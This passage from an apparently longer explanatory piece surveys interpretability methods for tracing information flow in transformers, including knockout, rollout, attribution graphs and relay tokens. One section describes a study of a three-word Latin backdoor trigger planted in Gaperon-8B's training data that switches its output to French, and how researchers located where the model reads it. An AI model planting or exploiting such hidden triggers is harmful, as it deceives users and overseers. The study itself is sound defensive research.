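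The last step is attribute extraction. The researchers applied the lens to what attention adds at the last position and checked whether its top token was the model's final answer. In GPT-2, this happened in at least one layer for 68.2% of the sentences, but less often when they blocked some of the reads:

| Positions that the last position could not read | Sentences with an extraction |
|---|---|
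| None blocked | 68.2% |
| All except itself and the last subject token | 44.4% |
| Non-subject tokens | 31.5% |
| Subject tokens | 30.2% |

The figure for the MLPs at the last position was 31.3%. The answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's state but first in what attention added, so attention did not simply copy a finished answer. The heads could select the answer only after the subject's state had been enriched. When the researchers gave upper layers the subject's states from early layers, extraction became up to 50% less frequent.

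The experiment shows that a fact must be present at the subject's position before the upper heads read that position, and that the relation must have reached the last position by then. The experiment used short sentences and facts already stored in the model's weights, so it does not show how a model carries information from the prompt across thousands of tokens.

Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, repeated the knockout with 672 facts on GPT-2, Llama 3, Mistral and several Mamba models, which carry a running state through the text instead of using standard attention. In all of them, blocking the subject in the later-middle layers reduced the probability of the right answer. GPT-2 depended on the relation in very early layers, while the Mamba models depended on it in later ones. The size of the window relative to the model also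 affected the results. The cuts did far more damage in the smallest models, where the nine-layer window covered 37.5% of the layers. In Mamba-1, blocking the last position's link to itself in the top nine layers raised the probability of the right answer to nearly 1. The researchers could not explain this, so not every change after a cut should be treated as a sign of normal function.

The role of the MLPs seems less consistent across models than the subject read. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen models, early attention layers contribute more to recall at the last subject token than MLPs do. Geva and colleagues cite an editing study in which researchers changed a stored fact by editing weights outside the layers where tracing had located it. Finding a step on the route therefore does not mean that researchers have to edit the model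 there.

### Several methods on one model

Khan and colleagues applied probes, knockout, patching and attention statistics to the same network, so the methods' findings can be compared. Their model, Laya, has 28 layers and no causal mask. It answers a question by choosing among options, each written as a name and a description. A marker token stands before each option, and the model scores the option from the state at that marker. When the researchers moved each name to another option's description, a version of the model that they had trained further picked the option with the right name and the wrong description in 67% of 320 cases.

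Probes could decode the name at the marker from the first layer on, but the reads that mattered came about 14 layers later, so a researcher using only probes would have looked too low in the network. Blocking each marker from its own name in layers 14 to 17 (counting from zero) reduced the errors from 67% to 16%, while accuracy with the original names stayed at 90%. Blocking the markers from the question or the text had no effect. Patching in clean marker states restored the right choice from layer 16. Knockout and patching disturb the network in different ways, so their agreement is good evidence for the location.

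Attention weights were a better guide to which layers mattered than to which heads did. Blocking tended to have more effect in layers where the markers attended more to the names, with a rank correlation of 0.73 (1 would mean the same order, 0 no relation). Across individual heads the correlation was 0.01, and the heads that attended most to the names were not the ones whose removal had the most effect. This correlation may be low partly because removing any one head changed the error rate by at most 9 points, which leaves little variation to predict.

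Another version of the model, trained with shuffled names, followed the wrong description in only 11% of cases. Blocking its markers from the names reduced this to 5%, which suggests that the name route had almost disappeared. But when the researchers blocked the descriptions instead, the models trained this way went back to following the name in 56–58% of cases. The name route was still intact, but a stronger route had outweighed it. A route can therefore work even if blocking it alone has little effect, and testing blocks in combination helps to reveal it. The results come from synthetic questions and a single architecture. Of the 12 scorable predictions that the researchers wrote down beforehand, 9 failed, including the one about which layers read the name.

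### Attention rollout

Each intervention tests one part of a route. Researchers who want the whole route often start from the attention weights, because the model already computes them. Weights from a single upper layer can mislead because the states there already mix content from many tokens, so a head that attends to position 40 may be picking up information that came from position 3.

Attention rollout, from Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, follows the weights back to the input. Let $P^{\ell}$ be the table of attention weights in layer $\ell$, averaged over heads, with one row for each reading position. Half of each updated state is taken to come from attention and half from the state's own previous value:

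$$A^{\ell} = 0.5\,P^{\ell} + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = A^{L}A^{L-1}\cdots A^{1}$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which stands for content that stays in place. Multiplying the matrices multiplies the shares along each path and adds up all the paths. Take three tokens and two layers, with these attention weights:

$$P^1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.6&0.4&0\\0.2&0.6&0.2\end{pmatrix},\qquad P^2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.4&0.6&0\\0&0.8&0.2\end{pmatrix}$$

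Averaging each with the identity matrix gives

$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.3&0.7&0\\0.1&0.3&0.6\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.2&0.8&0\\0&0.4&0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

and their product is

$$R=A^2A^1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.44&0.56&0\\0.18&0.46&0.36\end{pmatrix}$$

In layer 2, the attention weight from position 3 to position 1 is zero to the precision shown, yet rollout attributes 18% of position 3's final state to token 1. Of this, 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 goes through position 2, and 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 moves to position 3 in layer 1 and stays there. The remaining path, on which the content stays at position 1 in layer 1 and moves to position 3 in layer 2, contributes nothing.

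Abnar and Zuidema tested the method on a six-layer model that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each input token in turn with a blank and measured the change in the output. For the top layer, the rank correlation with these effects was 0.29 for raw attention weights and 0.71 for rollout. On a larger model that classifies the sentiment of reviews, they used gradients as the comparison, and the correlations were only 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout.

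Rollout assumes that content moves in proportion to attention weight. It ignores the MLPs and the value vectors, so a token with a weight of 0.9 counts fully even if its value vector is close to zero. The survey by Ferrando and colleagues mentions criticism of rollout's simple assumptions and describes alternatives that use the length of the weighted value vectors. Abnar and Zuidema also warned about using rollout on models with a causal mask, which they did not test. In these models, position 1 can attend only to itself, so rollout always attributes its content entirely to token 1, while every later position can pick up more of token 1 at each layer. If the two layers above repeated many times, rollout would assign nearly everything to token 1.

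### Information flow routes

Ferrando and Voita's method works on the vectors that a model adds together, instead of on the attention weights alone. It starts from the state that produces the prediction and works down:

1. Write the state as the sum of what it received, with one vector for each head and source position, one for the MLP and one for the previous state at the same position.
2. Calculate how much each vector contributes to the sum.
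3. Keep the links above a threshold, for example 4%, and discard the rest.
4. Repeat for every state at the other end of a link that remains.

For a sum $y = z_1+\dots+z_m$, a vector counts as important if it is close to the total:

$$\text{importance}(z_j) = \frac{p_j}{\sum_k p_k}, \qquad p_j = \max\big(\lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert z_j-y\rVert_1,\,0\big)$$

The notation $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ means the sum of the absolute values. For example, the vectors (3, 0), (1, 2) and (−1, −1) add up to (3, 1), which has length 4. Their distances from the total are 1, 3 and 6, so the $p_j$ are 3, 1 and 0, and the importances are 75%, 25% and 0%. The example also shows a weakness of the method, which counts the third vector as irrelevant even though it removed content that would otherwise have been in the state.

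A route found this way shows which components supplied most of each state. Finding it takes one run of the model and no second prompt. On a task with 50 examples, this took 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for an automated search by patching. The routes included most of the heads that earlier patching studies had found, as well as heads that are active on almost any text, such as those that attend to the preceding token. These general heads disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for a contrasting prompt. *The Same But Different* (2024), which used both methods on multilingual language models, also notes that information flow routes give larger and more generic circuits (sets of components that carry out a task together), while path patching needs minimal pairs of prompts.

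A component can supply a large part of a state without affecting the answer. The method does not test what happens when a component is removed, so the routes it finds are hypotheses that need to be tested by intervention.

### Attribution graphs

Heads and MLPs are large components that do many things at once. Anthropic's attribution graphs, introduced by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use smaller units called features. Each feature is active on few inputs and often corresponds to something that people can name, such as "Texas" or "the word before was Aunt". The procedure is:

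1. Train a second network, the cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs from features. A feature reads the residual stream in one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.
2. Run the original model on a prompt, and record its attention weights and normalization factors. From here on, treat them as constants.
3. Replace the MLPs with the features, and add an error term wherever the features do not reproduce the MLP output exactly.
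4. Calculate the effect of every active feature on every later one.
5. Remove the parts of the graph that barely influence the output, and test what remains by changing features in the original model.

With the attention weights fixed, everything between two features is linear. The effect of a source feature $s$ on a later feature $r$ is therefore the activation of the source times a constant:

$$E_{s\to r} = x_s\,w_{s\to r}$$

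The constant $w_{s\to r}$ sums over all the paths from $s$ to $r$ through attention heads and the residual stream. A feature's total input is the sum of the effects that reach it.

In one example, a language model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph for this completion has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path runs through features for the word's first letter to features that promote "DAG". This route is much more detailed than a list of important attention heads would be.

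However, the graph describes a replacement model, which can differ from the original. In an 18-layer test model, the features alone gave the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts, which the researchers had limited to tokens that the model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Error terms make the outputs match exactly for the prompt under study, so that match isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way. Interventions provide better evidence. When the researchers removed a feature from the original model, the effects on other features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the graph's estimates of that feature's influence. When they compared whole states after a disturbance, the two models agreed fairly well one layer later but diverged in higher layers.

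A short path in a graph doesn't show that the model needed few layers. Because a feature can write to many layers, a chain of similar features collapses into one. Paths from the input to the output averaged 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 when each layer had its own transcoder. On a prompt about capital cities, a path of seven "Copenhagen" features became features in layer 1. Error terms can also hide the route. When a request for malware used scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and the researchers could not trace the model's refusal back to those words.

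### Why a head attends where it does

The most serious objection to these graphs is that they don't explain why attention heads attend to one word and not another. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". The graph has a strong link from the first "Sally" to the output, which is correct but uninformative because the graph takes the heads' attention to that word as given. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts for which this omission made the graph essentially useless. Rollout and information flow routes have the same limitation, as do newer attribution graphs. *DifFRACT* (2026), which builds attribution graphs for an image generator, also keeps the attention weights constant and leaves their causes to future work.

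Kamath and colleagues addressed the problem four months after the original paper. An attention score is the product of two states, so if each state is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs. With $f_i$ for the direction of a feature, and $x_i$ and $y_m$ for the strengths of the features at the reading position $t$ and the source position $j$:

$$q_t\cdot k_j = \sum_i\sum_m x_i\,y_m\,\big(f_iW_QW_K^{\top}f_m^{\top}\big) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

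Each term shows how much a pair of features raised or lowered the score. A second calculation divides each link in the graph among the heads that carried it.

For "Aunt Sally", this revealed two steps. First, heads at "Sally" attended to the title before the name and copied the information that this is an aunt's name. Later heads at the second "Aunt" attended to "Sally" because it carried that information and because it was a name. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from what these later heads matched against at "Sally", the model stopped repeating the name and predicted common names for aunts instead.

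Another case shows how much a graph with fixed attention can miss. The model answered "Yes" when asked whether it is right that a banana is yellow, and "No" when "red" replaced "yellow" in the question. In both graphs, similar features at "banana" led to the answer. The difference lay in which attention heads attended to "banana", with one group doing so when the colour was right and another when it was wrong. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads' queries reversed the answer.

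The researchers also measured how components compensate for a cut. They had to alter 3–10% of all heads to change the "Sally" prediction, but fewer than half as many when they kept the attention of the other heads fixed. They suspect that when one head stops attending to a word, a head in a later layer starts to. Removing one head at a time can therefore make every head look unimportant. Holding the other heads fixed shows what a head contributed in the original run. To test whether the model can do without that head, researchers have to let the others react.

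The new method explains attention scores, but an attention weight also depends on the scores of all competing positions, and researchers still have to look for those influences by hand. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) starts from the queries and keys and splits their shared space into a few interpretable parts. When a query and a key match in one of these parts, they produce a high score.

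Draye and colleagues trained existing models further with a penalty on attention links, until GPT-2 used 0.22% of its links and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo used 0.44%, with almost the same prediction loss. Explaining the models' behaviour on test tasks then took up to four times fewer heads and up to a hundred times fewer links between components. This shows that a model can predict almost as well with few attention links, but not which links the original model relied on, because the extra training may have created new routes.

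### Tracing in long inputs

Most tracing studies use prompts of a sentence or two. Rosser, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) note in *Stream* that many recent studies leave texts of more than 100 tokens to future work. The main reason is the amount of computation required. A model with 32 layers has 3.2 million hidden states for a text of 100,000 tokens, and exact patching needs a run for each. According to *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), the total computation grows with the number of components times the square of the text's length. The paper proposes an approximation that needs only one backward pass, however many components there are.

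Attribution graphs take a lot of computation and human effort, even for short inputs. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that producing a graph for one simple question about an image took 20 minutes on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor. Ameisen and colleagues found that the graph for a short prompt can have millions of links. After the graph is pruned, someone still has to interpret the remaining features. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) presents a way to automate this step.

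Probes scale best to long texts. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) tested them on texts of up to a million tokens. Training on long texts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones because the stored states no longer fitted in memory. A probe design trained only on short texts did almost as well on long ones, with an error rate of 2.53% compared with 2.38%. Such a probe can detect that something is present in a long text, but it does not trace how that information moved through the model.

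Researchers can also trace an answer to its source in the input without examining the model's layers. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) searches a long input for the passages that contributed most to an output.

Rosser and colleagues came closest to mapping routes through long texts. Storing the attention weights of one head for 100,000 tokens takes 20 GB, so storing them for a whole model takes terabytes. Their algorithm, Stream, avoids this by dividing the text into blocks, usually of 32 tokens, and repeatedly narrowing down which earlier blocks each block attends to most. It looks for the fewest links the model needs to produce the same next two tokens. Stream could discard 97–99% of the links on reasoning texts of 3,000 to 10,000 tokens. It discarded 90–96% in a retrieval test where the model had to find one sentence planted in a text of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens.

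They then compared a run that had just enough links to find the sentence with one that had too few. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the extra links formed two routes from the sentence to the output, one through two blocks in the second half of the text and the other through the last few blocks. The model had to produce its answer with only the remaining links, so this is an intervention and better evidence than attention weights alone. But keeping two tokens unchanged is a weak test, and the map covers only attention, not the MLPs. On the reasoning texts, the heads that stood out changed with the length of the text, so a route found at 1,000 tokens may not be the one the model uses at 20,000.

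## Positions that collect information and pass it on

In the 1,000-token text that Rosser and colleagues mapped, information from the planted sentence reached the output through blocks of text between the sentence and the output. Researchers have found similar indirect routes in much shorter prompts, where an intermediate token serves as a relay position. In the early or middle layers, this token gathers content from earlier text, and the position that makes the prediction then reads the result from it.

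### Relays and direct reads

Suppose content has to get from a source position $s$ to a target position $t$. In a direct read, an attention head at $t$ attends to $s$. In a relay, a head at a position $r$ between them attends to $s$ in one layer, and a head at $t$ attends to $r$ in a higher layer.

Passing information through an intermediate position takes an extra attention step, but it lets the model combine words before a distant position reads them. A head that reads "never" and "fail" directly gets only an average of two vectors, each made at its own position. If "fail" has already read "never", a single state can hold the meaning of the phrase. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, observed this in GPT-2 Small. They found a direction in the residual stream that separates positive from negative words. In "You never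 fail", the state at "fail" started on the negative side and crossed to the positive side a few layers later. Between 78% and 100% of 27 negated words switched sides, depending on how the researchers computed the direction.

A relay can also mean that a later attention head doesn't have to find every relevant word. If a comma summarises the clause before it, the head needs to attend only to the comma.

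Attention weights alone can't distinguish a relay from a direct read, but interventions can:

| Intervention | Effect if the reader uses only the source | Effect if the reader uses only the relay |
|---|---|---|
| Block $t$ from reading $s$ | Answer fails | No change |
| Block $r$ from reading $s$ | No change | Answer fails |
| Block $t$ from reading $r$ | No change | Answer fails |
| Replace the state at $r$ with one from another run | No change | Answer follows the other run |

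Real results often fall between the two columns because a model can use both routes at once. Blocking $r$ from attending to $s$ also has no effect in layers after $r$ has finished gathering information from $s$. Patching gives the strongest evidence when the relay token is the same in both runs. For example, a comma after "John loves parties" has the same embedding as a comma after "John hates parties", so any difference between their later states must come from the preceding text.

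### Summaries at labels and commas

People often give a language model a few solved examples before the real task. A prompt might contain one review followed by "Sentiment: Positive", another followed by "Sentiment: Negative", and then a new review followed by "Sentiment:". Each label word comes after the text it describes, so its position can attend to that text.

In *Label Words are Anchors*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether label words collect information and pass it on in GPT2-XL and GPT-J, using four classification tasks with one example per class. When they stopped the label words from attending to any preceding text in the first five layers, the models' answers changed considerably. Doing this in the last five layers, or to randomly chosen other words, had almost no effect. In the upper layers, the label that received more attention from the last position tended to be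 the model's answer. This correlation is weaker evidence, because an attention head could attend to a label simply to copy the word.

The researchers then removed the examples and kept only some of their hidden states, which the models could read while processing the new text. With only the label states, the models began to favour common words such as "the" over the labels. Adding the states of formatting words such as "Review:" and "Sentiment:" fixed this.

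| What remained of the examples | Accuracy, GPT-J | Accuracy, GPT2-XL |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 56.8% | 51.9% |
| States at labels and formatting | 55.6% | 45.0% |
| States at formatting and other words (best of 20 random choices) | 52.3% | 41.7% |
| Only the text of labels and formatting | 40.8% | 38.8% |

The second and fourth rows use the same words and differ only in that the model computed the second row's states with the full examples present. GPT-J's 15-point advantage must therefore come from content that those positions had gathered. The third row weakens the case that labels are special collection points. A lucky choice of other words did almost as well in GPT-J, and the formatting words may have held part of the summary.

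Punctuation can also collect information and pass it on. Tigges and colleagues gave Pythia-2.8B a story in which one person loves parties and another hates them. Both receive an invitation to a gala, and the model has to predict whether one of them feels "excited" or "nervous". The researchers patched in content from a story with the opposite feelings, keeping the attention weights fixed so that later heads attended to the patched positions as much as before. The commas carried about as much of the relevant content as the phrases they followed. Patching only the phrases reduced the score gap between the two answers by 38%, patching only the commas reduced it by 37%, and patching both reduced it by 75%.

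Punctuation became more important relative to the phrases as distance increased. The researchers now ended each statement of preference with a full stop, added irrelevant sentences after it, and measured the ratio of the effect of patching the full stops to that of patching the phrases. The ratio was 0.29 with no added text, 0.63 with 10 added tokens, 0.92 with 18 and 1.15 with 22. Relays could plausibly become still more important over thousands of tokens, but the experiment covered only a very short range.

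They also tested film reviews written by people, using only reviews that contained a comma and that the model had classified correctly. Removing the sentiment direction from every token reduced accuracy from 100% to 62%, while removing it only at commas reduced accuracy to 82%, so commas account for almost half of the loss in accuracy. The gap between the two answers' scores fell by 71% in the first case and 18% in the second, so commas account for only a quarter of that drop.

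*Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a single direction may not fully capture sentiment. This seems to matter little at the commas, where replacing each comma's entire state with the average comma state reduced accuracy to 81%, almost the same as removing only the direction.

In GPT-2 Small, the attention heads that produced the verdict on a film read from a later "movie" token that had collected sentiment from the adjective and the verb, but they also read from those two words directly. Tigges and colleagues therefore call such summaries partial bottlenecks. The architecture does not force information through them, because later positions can still read the original words.

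### Chains of function words

Function words in general might pass on context, as commas can pass on sentiment. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, propose that articles, prepositions and punctuation marks each hold context over a limited distance. These tokens are so frequent that their ranges would overlap and form a relay chain through a clause. They calculated that 96–98% of other tokens in English encyclopedia text lie within range of at least one function word. However, they took some of the ranges from tests in which these words had shown little or no special role, so the figure mostly reflects how common function words are.

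In their first intervention, they replaced function words with line breaks and measured how much the probability of a later word fell. For comparison, they replaced the same number of content words. In OPT-1.3B, replacing prepositions lowered the probability more than replacing content words at 16 of 21 distances. The same was true at 7 of 20 distances in GPT-2 and at none of 21 in Llama-3.2-1B.

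Inserting commas at likely clause boundaries lowered GPT-2's probability for the target word by 0.007 at a distance of 80 tokens, compared with 0.029 for inserting random content words in random places. This comparison makes the commas look more helpful than they were, since random words would be expected to do more harm. Llama-3.2-3B was the only model in which the target word clearly ranked higher than it did with the unaltered text.

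The most direct test of the proposal increased the attention that function words receive. Dangal and Shakya added a constant $\delta$ to their scores before the softmax, in every head and layer:

$$\frac{q_t\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{q_t\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} + \delta \quad\text{if token } j \text{ is a function word}$$

With $\delta=2$, attention to function words five tokens back rose by 16–24%. GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B did not improve. Llama-3.2-3B got worse, although that result comes from only two runs. OPT-1.3B improved by 1.6 percentage points on average at distances of 10–30 tokens and lost 0.3 points at 40–90, for a net effect of about zero.

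Dangal and Shakya conclude that function words contribute through what their hidden states contain rather than how much attention they get. Inserting a comma creates a new state that can gather content, whereas extra attention only increases the weight on existing states. This is plausible, but increasing attention to function words is a poor test of whether relays exist. Training has already set each head's attention to suit its task, so pushing all heads toward the same words could do harm even if some of those words are essential relays. Dangal and Shakya also did not confirm that attention had shifted at the longer distances. Experiments that patch or block particular positions are more informative, and they support relays at some punctuation marks for some content, but not a general chain of function words.

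### Content stored for words not yet written

The relays described so far hold summaries of text the model has read, but a relay can also hold content for text the model has yet to write. In 2025 Anthropic published a study of rhyming in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku in the Transformer Circuits Thread, its online series of interpretability papers. In the example from Anthropic's shorter account of the study, the first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model wrote the second line, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

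Attribution graphs showed that features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. These features influenced the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. At "like", they strengthened features for comparisons, which helped prepare a phrase that could end in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different transition that suited the alternative rhyme "habit". They also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the corresponding word in 70% of cases. These interventions show that information at the line break can steer the whole line. The 70% figure doesn't measure how often the model plans a rhyme on its own, because the researchers supplied the features.

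It is less clear why training produces states that are useful later. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two explanations. In pre-caching, the model computes features at one position that don't help predict the next token but will help at later positions. In breadcrumbs, the features that best predict the next token also happen to be those that later positions need.

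Ordinary training can reward both. Let $\ell_j$ be the loss for the prediction at position $j$ and $\theta_i$ the model's weights as used at position $i$. The weights are the same everywhere, so the total gradient adds up their effects at all positions:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell = \sum_i\sum_{j\ge i}\nabla_{\theta_i}\,\ell_j$$

The terms with $j=i$ improve the prediction at the current position. The terms with $j>i$ change the computation at position $i$ to improve later predictions, and only they reward pre-caching. Wu and his co-authors trained models without the $j>i$ terms, which they call myopic training. A myopic model can still read its earlier states, but training never adjusts those states to help predict later tokens. The myopia gap is how much worse a myopic model does than an ordinary one, and it measures how much pre-caching helps.

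The first experiment used a task that a small model could hardly solve without pre-caching. At each position, a two-layer transformer received a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$. It had to return $x_n$ when the switch was off and the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the ten preceding numbers when it was on. An ordinary model computed the sine of each number in layer 1, although that sine was useless at its own position, and later positions read and added up the stored sines in layer 2. When the switch was on 30% of the time, the ordinary model's scaled error was 0.003, compared with 1.03 for the myopic model and 1.26 for one that always returned zero. The ordinary model stored the sines even when the switch was on only 1% of the time and about 90% of them were never needed.

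On natural text, the difference was much smaller. The researchers trained versions of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters from scratch and measured their prediction loss:

| Training | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier states | 5.33 |

The myopic model got about 94% of the benefit of reading earlier text, so breadcrumbs explain most of that benefit for a model of this size. It did slightly better than the ordinary model at the start of a text, where there was little stored work to read, but fell behind as the text went on. Among Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap between the myopic and ordinary versions grew with size. Those models started from ordinary checkpoints, so part of their gap may come from having to train away behavior they had already learned. All the training texts were 64 tokens long, which left little room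 for planning over long distances.

The poem study fits the trend toward more pre-caching in larger models, but the plan at the line break could partly be a breadcrumb, because knowing that the line will end in "rabbit" also helps to predict the words before it. If a myopically trained model of similar size still planned its rhymes, that would be strong evidence for the breadcrumb explanation.

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Planning from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, looked for planning by compressing groups of hidden states into a small set of codes and estimating the mutual information between codes from different parts of a run. When small transformers learned a formal grammar, the states before the output were informative mainly about the next token. When the models had to find a path through a graph, the states also contained information about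 later steps. New predictions depended most on recent positions, although earlier ones remained informative. These results show that the planning horizon varies with the task, but they cannot distinguish pre-caching from breadcrumbs, because mutual information doesn't show whether a state contains future content at the expense of the current prediction.

### From pictures to answers

Models that process images or video turn them into tokens and place them in the same sequence as the text. This makes relays easier to study, because the source, the question and the answer occupy separate parts of the sequence. In *Map the Flow*, Kim, Kim and Han (2025) used attention knockout on several video models. Their main model had 32 layers and represented each video as eight frames of 144 tokens each.

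In one study of video question answering, information moved through three overlapping stages. In roughly layers 6–15, video tokens attended to tokens from earlier frames, which let the model represent movement and order. The question tokens attended to the video tokens in layers 6–20, and the last position attended to the question tokens in layers 16–25. The probability of the right answer at the last position began to rise sharply around layer 20. Blocking attention between frames in the lower half of the stack reduced accuracy by 18–61%, depending on the task, on questions that the model had previously answered correctly. In one case, it changed the answer from "stand up" to "sit on a chair".

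Of the words in the question, the last position read mainly those of the correct answer option. For questions about the order of actions, those words had mostly read the video content directly. For questions about an object's direction or the number of moving objects, the content passed through two relays, first the rest of the question and then the option.

To test whether these routes were sufficient, Kim and colleagues kept them and blocked all other attention links, including those from the last position to the video, which left 42% of the links. Accuracy on TVBench, a test of video understanding, was 51.2%, compared with 51.5% for the full model and 40.1% when they blocked the same number of links at random. They had used TVBench to find the routes, so a second test, TOMATO, gives better evidence that the result generalizes. Accuracy on TOMATO fell from 30.2% to 29.2%.

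Blocking the direct route can therefore leave a model's performance almost intact. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model for images and text. Blocking the answer position from reading the question in all 36 layers reduced accuracy only from 58.8% to 53.2% on 250 yes/no questions placed after the image. Tokens between the question and the answer position could still read the question, so its content could still reach the answer position in two steps.

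The drop is larger than it looks, since guessing would give about 50%. The researchers also did not fully test the two-step route as an explanation, because a wider block that included the tokens in between gave less clear results.

When the question came last, blocking the answer position from attending to the image had no effect on accuracy. Any image information the model used must therefore have reached the answer through other positions, probably those of the question, as in the video models. When the question came before the image, blocking the answer position from the image reduced accuracy by 9.6 points, while blocking it from the question had no measurable effect. Abhinandan and colleagues interpret this as a failure to use the question. But by their own two-step argument, some of the question's content could still have reached the answer through the image tokens, which had attended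 to the question.

### Summarising before the question arrives

Because of the causal mask, a relay position that comes before the question has to summarise the text without access to the question. For example, the full stop after "John hates parties" may hold John's attitude, but the question could be about who was mentioned first.

Abhinandan and colleagues demonstrated this limit by asking a model about a picture of a living room with a television and a sleeping cat. They asked either which sport was on television or what the cat was doing. When the question came after the image, the image tokens had the same states in every layer for both questions. When the question came first, the states differed, and their cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point in the same direction) fell to 0.825 in the final layer.

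An unsuitable summary does not necessarily make the model fail, because it can still read the original tokens from the KV cache. Removing those tokens can lower performance. When Wang and colleagues kept only the states of labels and formatting from the examples, GPT2-XL lost almost seven points, while GPT-J lost just over one.

Putting the question first lets every later position attend to it, but leaves it hundreds of tokens from the answer position. On NaturalBench, which counts a group of four image–question pairs as correct only if all four answers are right, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 35.1% with the question last and 27.0% with it first. With the question first, the answer position's peak attention to it was less than half as high. Having image states that reflected the question did not make up for the greater distance.

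Repeating the question on both sides of the image brought NaturalBench accuracy back to 35.0%, no better than putting the question last. On Winoground, which tests whether a model can match images to captions that use the same words in different orders, it raised accuracy from 31.8% to 37.5%. Showing both the image and the question twice gave 37.4% on NaturalBench and 40.3% on Winoground.

Tokens in the second copy of the image can attend to the question and to the whole first copy. Gemma-3-27B improved from 20.8% to 31.8% on Winoground when it received both image and question twice. Access to the whole first copy cannot explain much of this gain, because the model's image tokens can already attend to each other in both directions. In text-only models, some studies found that repeating the question improved reasoning, while others found no significant gain.

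## When a later layer can no longer make use of a result

Moving content from one position to another takes a layer, and a model has a fixed number of layers. Suppose a 32-layer model works out in layer 20 that a phrase refers to John Lennon. Layer 21 is the first that can read this result, at the same position or a later one. If the next step requires a fact about Lennon, one of layers 21 to 32 has to supply it. Each layer has its own weights, so the model cannot use the result to look up a fact that only the MLP in layer 10 can retrieve. Layer 10 runs again at every later token, but it can read only layer-9 states, which do not contain the result. Geva and colleagues' experiments suggest that this matters in practice, because the MLPs in GPT-2 that add facts about a name do much of this in early layers.

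The restriction applies only to results computed in late layers. An early result can remain in the residual stream, so layer 15 can read it even if layer 8 did not, provided that the layer-14 state at the source position still contains it and layer 15 has an attention head whose weights select it. Training produces such a head only if reading that content at that depth helped predict the training text.

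### A trigger that the model has to read early

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which later layers can no longer use a result. The developers of Gaperon-8B, a 32-layer model, planted a Latin phrase of three words and nine tokens in its training data. When this phrase follows an English text, the model continues in French. The switch still happens with the words in almost any order, but not when the tokens within them are scrambled.

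The researchers hid the trigger by setting its keys and values to zero in chosen layers of the model (numbered 0 to 31). The model stayed in English whenever they hid the trigger from layer 0 on, no matter how many later layers they included, but it still switched to French when they hid the trigger only in late layers. The trigger's effect weakened gradually as they hid it in earlier layers too, down to layer 17.

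They also replaced the trigger's embeddings with noise and then restored the original state at the last token alone. The French output began to return around layers 4 and 5, and the researchers conclude that attention heads gather the trigger at the last token in layers 3 to 7. The starting layer is uncertain, because restoring the layer-3 state recovered 1% of the effect when they used noise but 47% when they used common English words instead. From layer 28 on, corrupting the first eight trigger tokens made almost no difference, while corrupting the last one prevented the switch to French.

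Late layers can attend to the trigger tokens, but no late head reconstructs the signal from them. The experiment doesn't establish why. Zeroing the keys and values in layer 0 may also have stopped the trigger tokens from attending to one another, in which case their states never represented whole words that later heads could use.

The same trigger shows that a model can use an early result many layers later. Between layers 8 and 30, no single component added much to the signal at the last token, and in much of that range, probes trained to recognise French classified the state as English. The MLP in the final layer then turned the signal into French words, accounting for about 62% of the total effect.

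### "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is"

Two-hop questions test the timing constraint more directly, because the model needs the result of one lookup to begin the next. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", it can first find the bridge entity, John Lennon, and then Lennon's spouse, Yoko Ono. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) built 82,020 such queries from Wikidata and tested six models.

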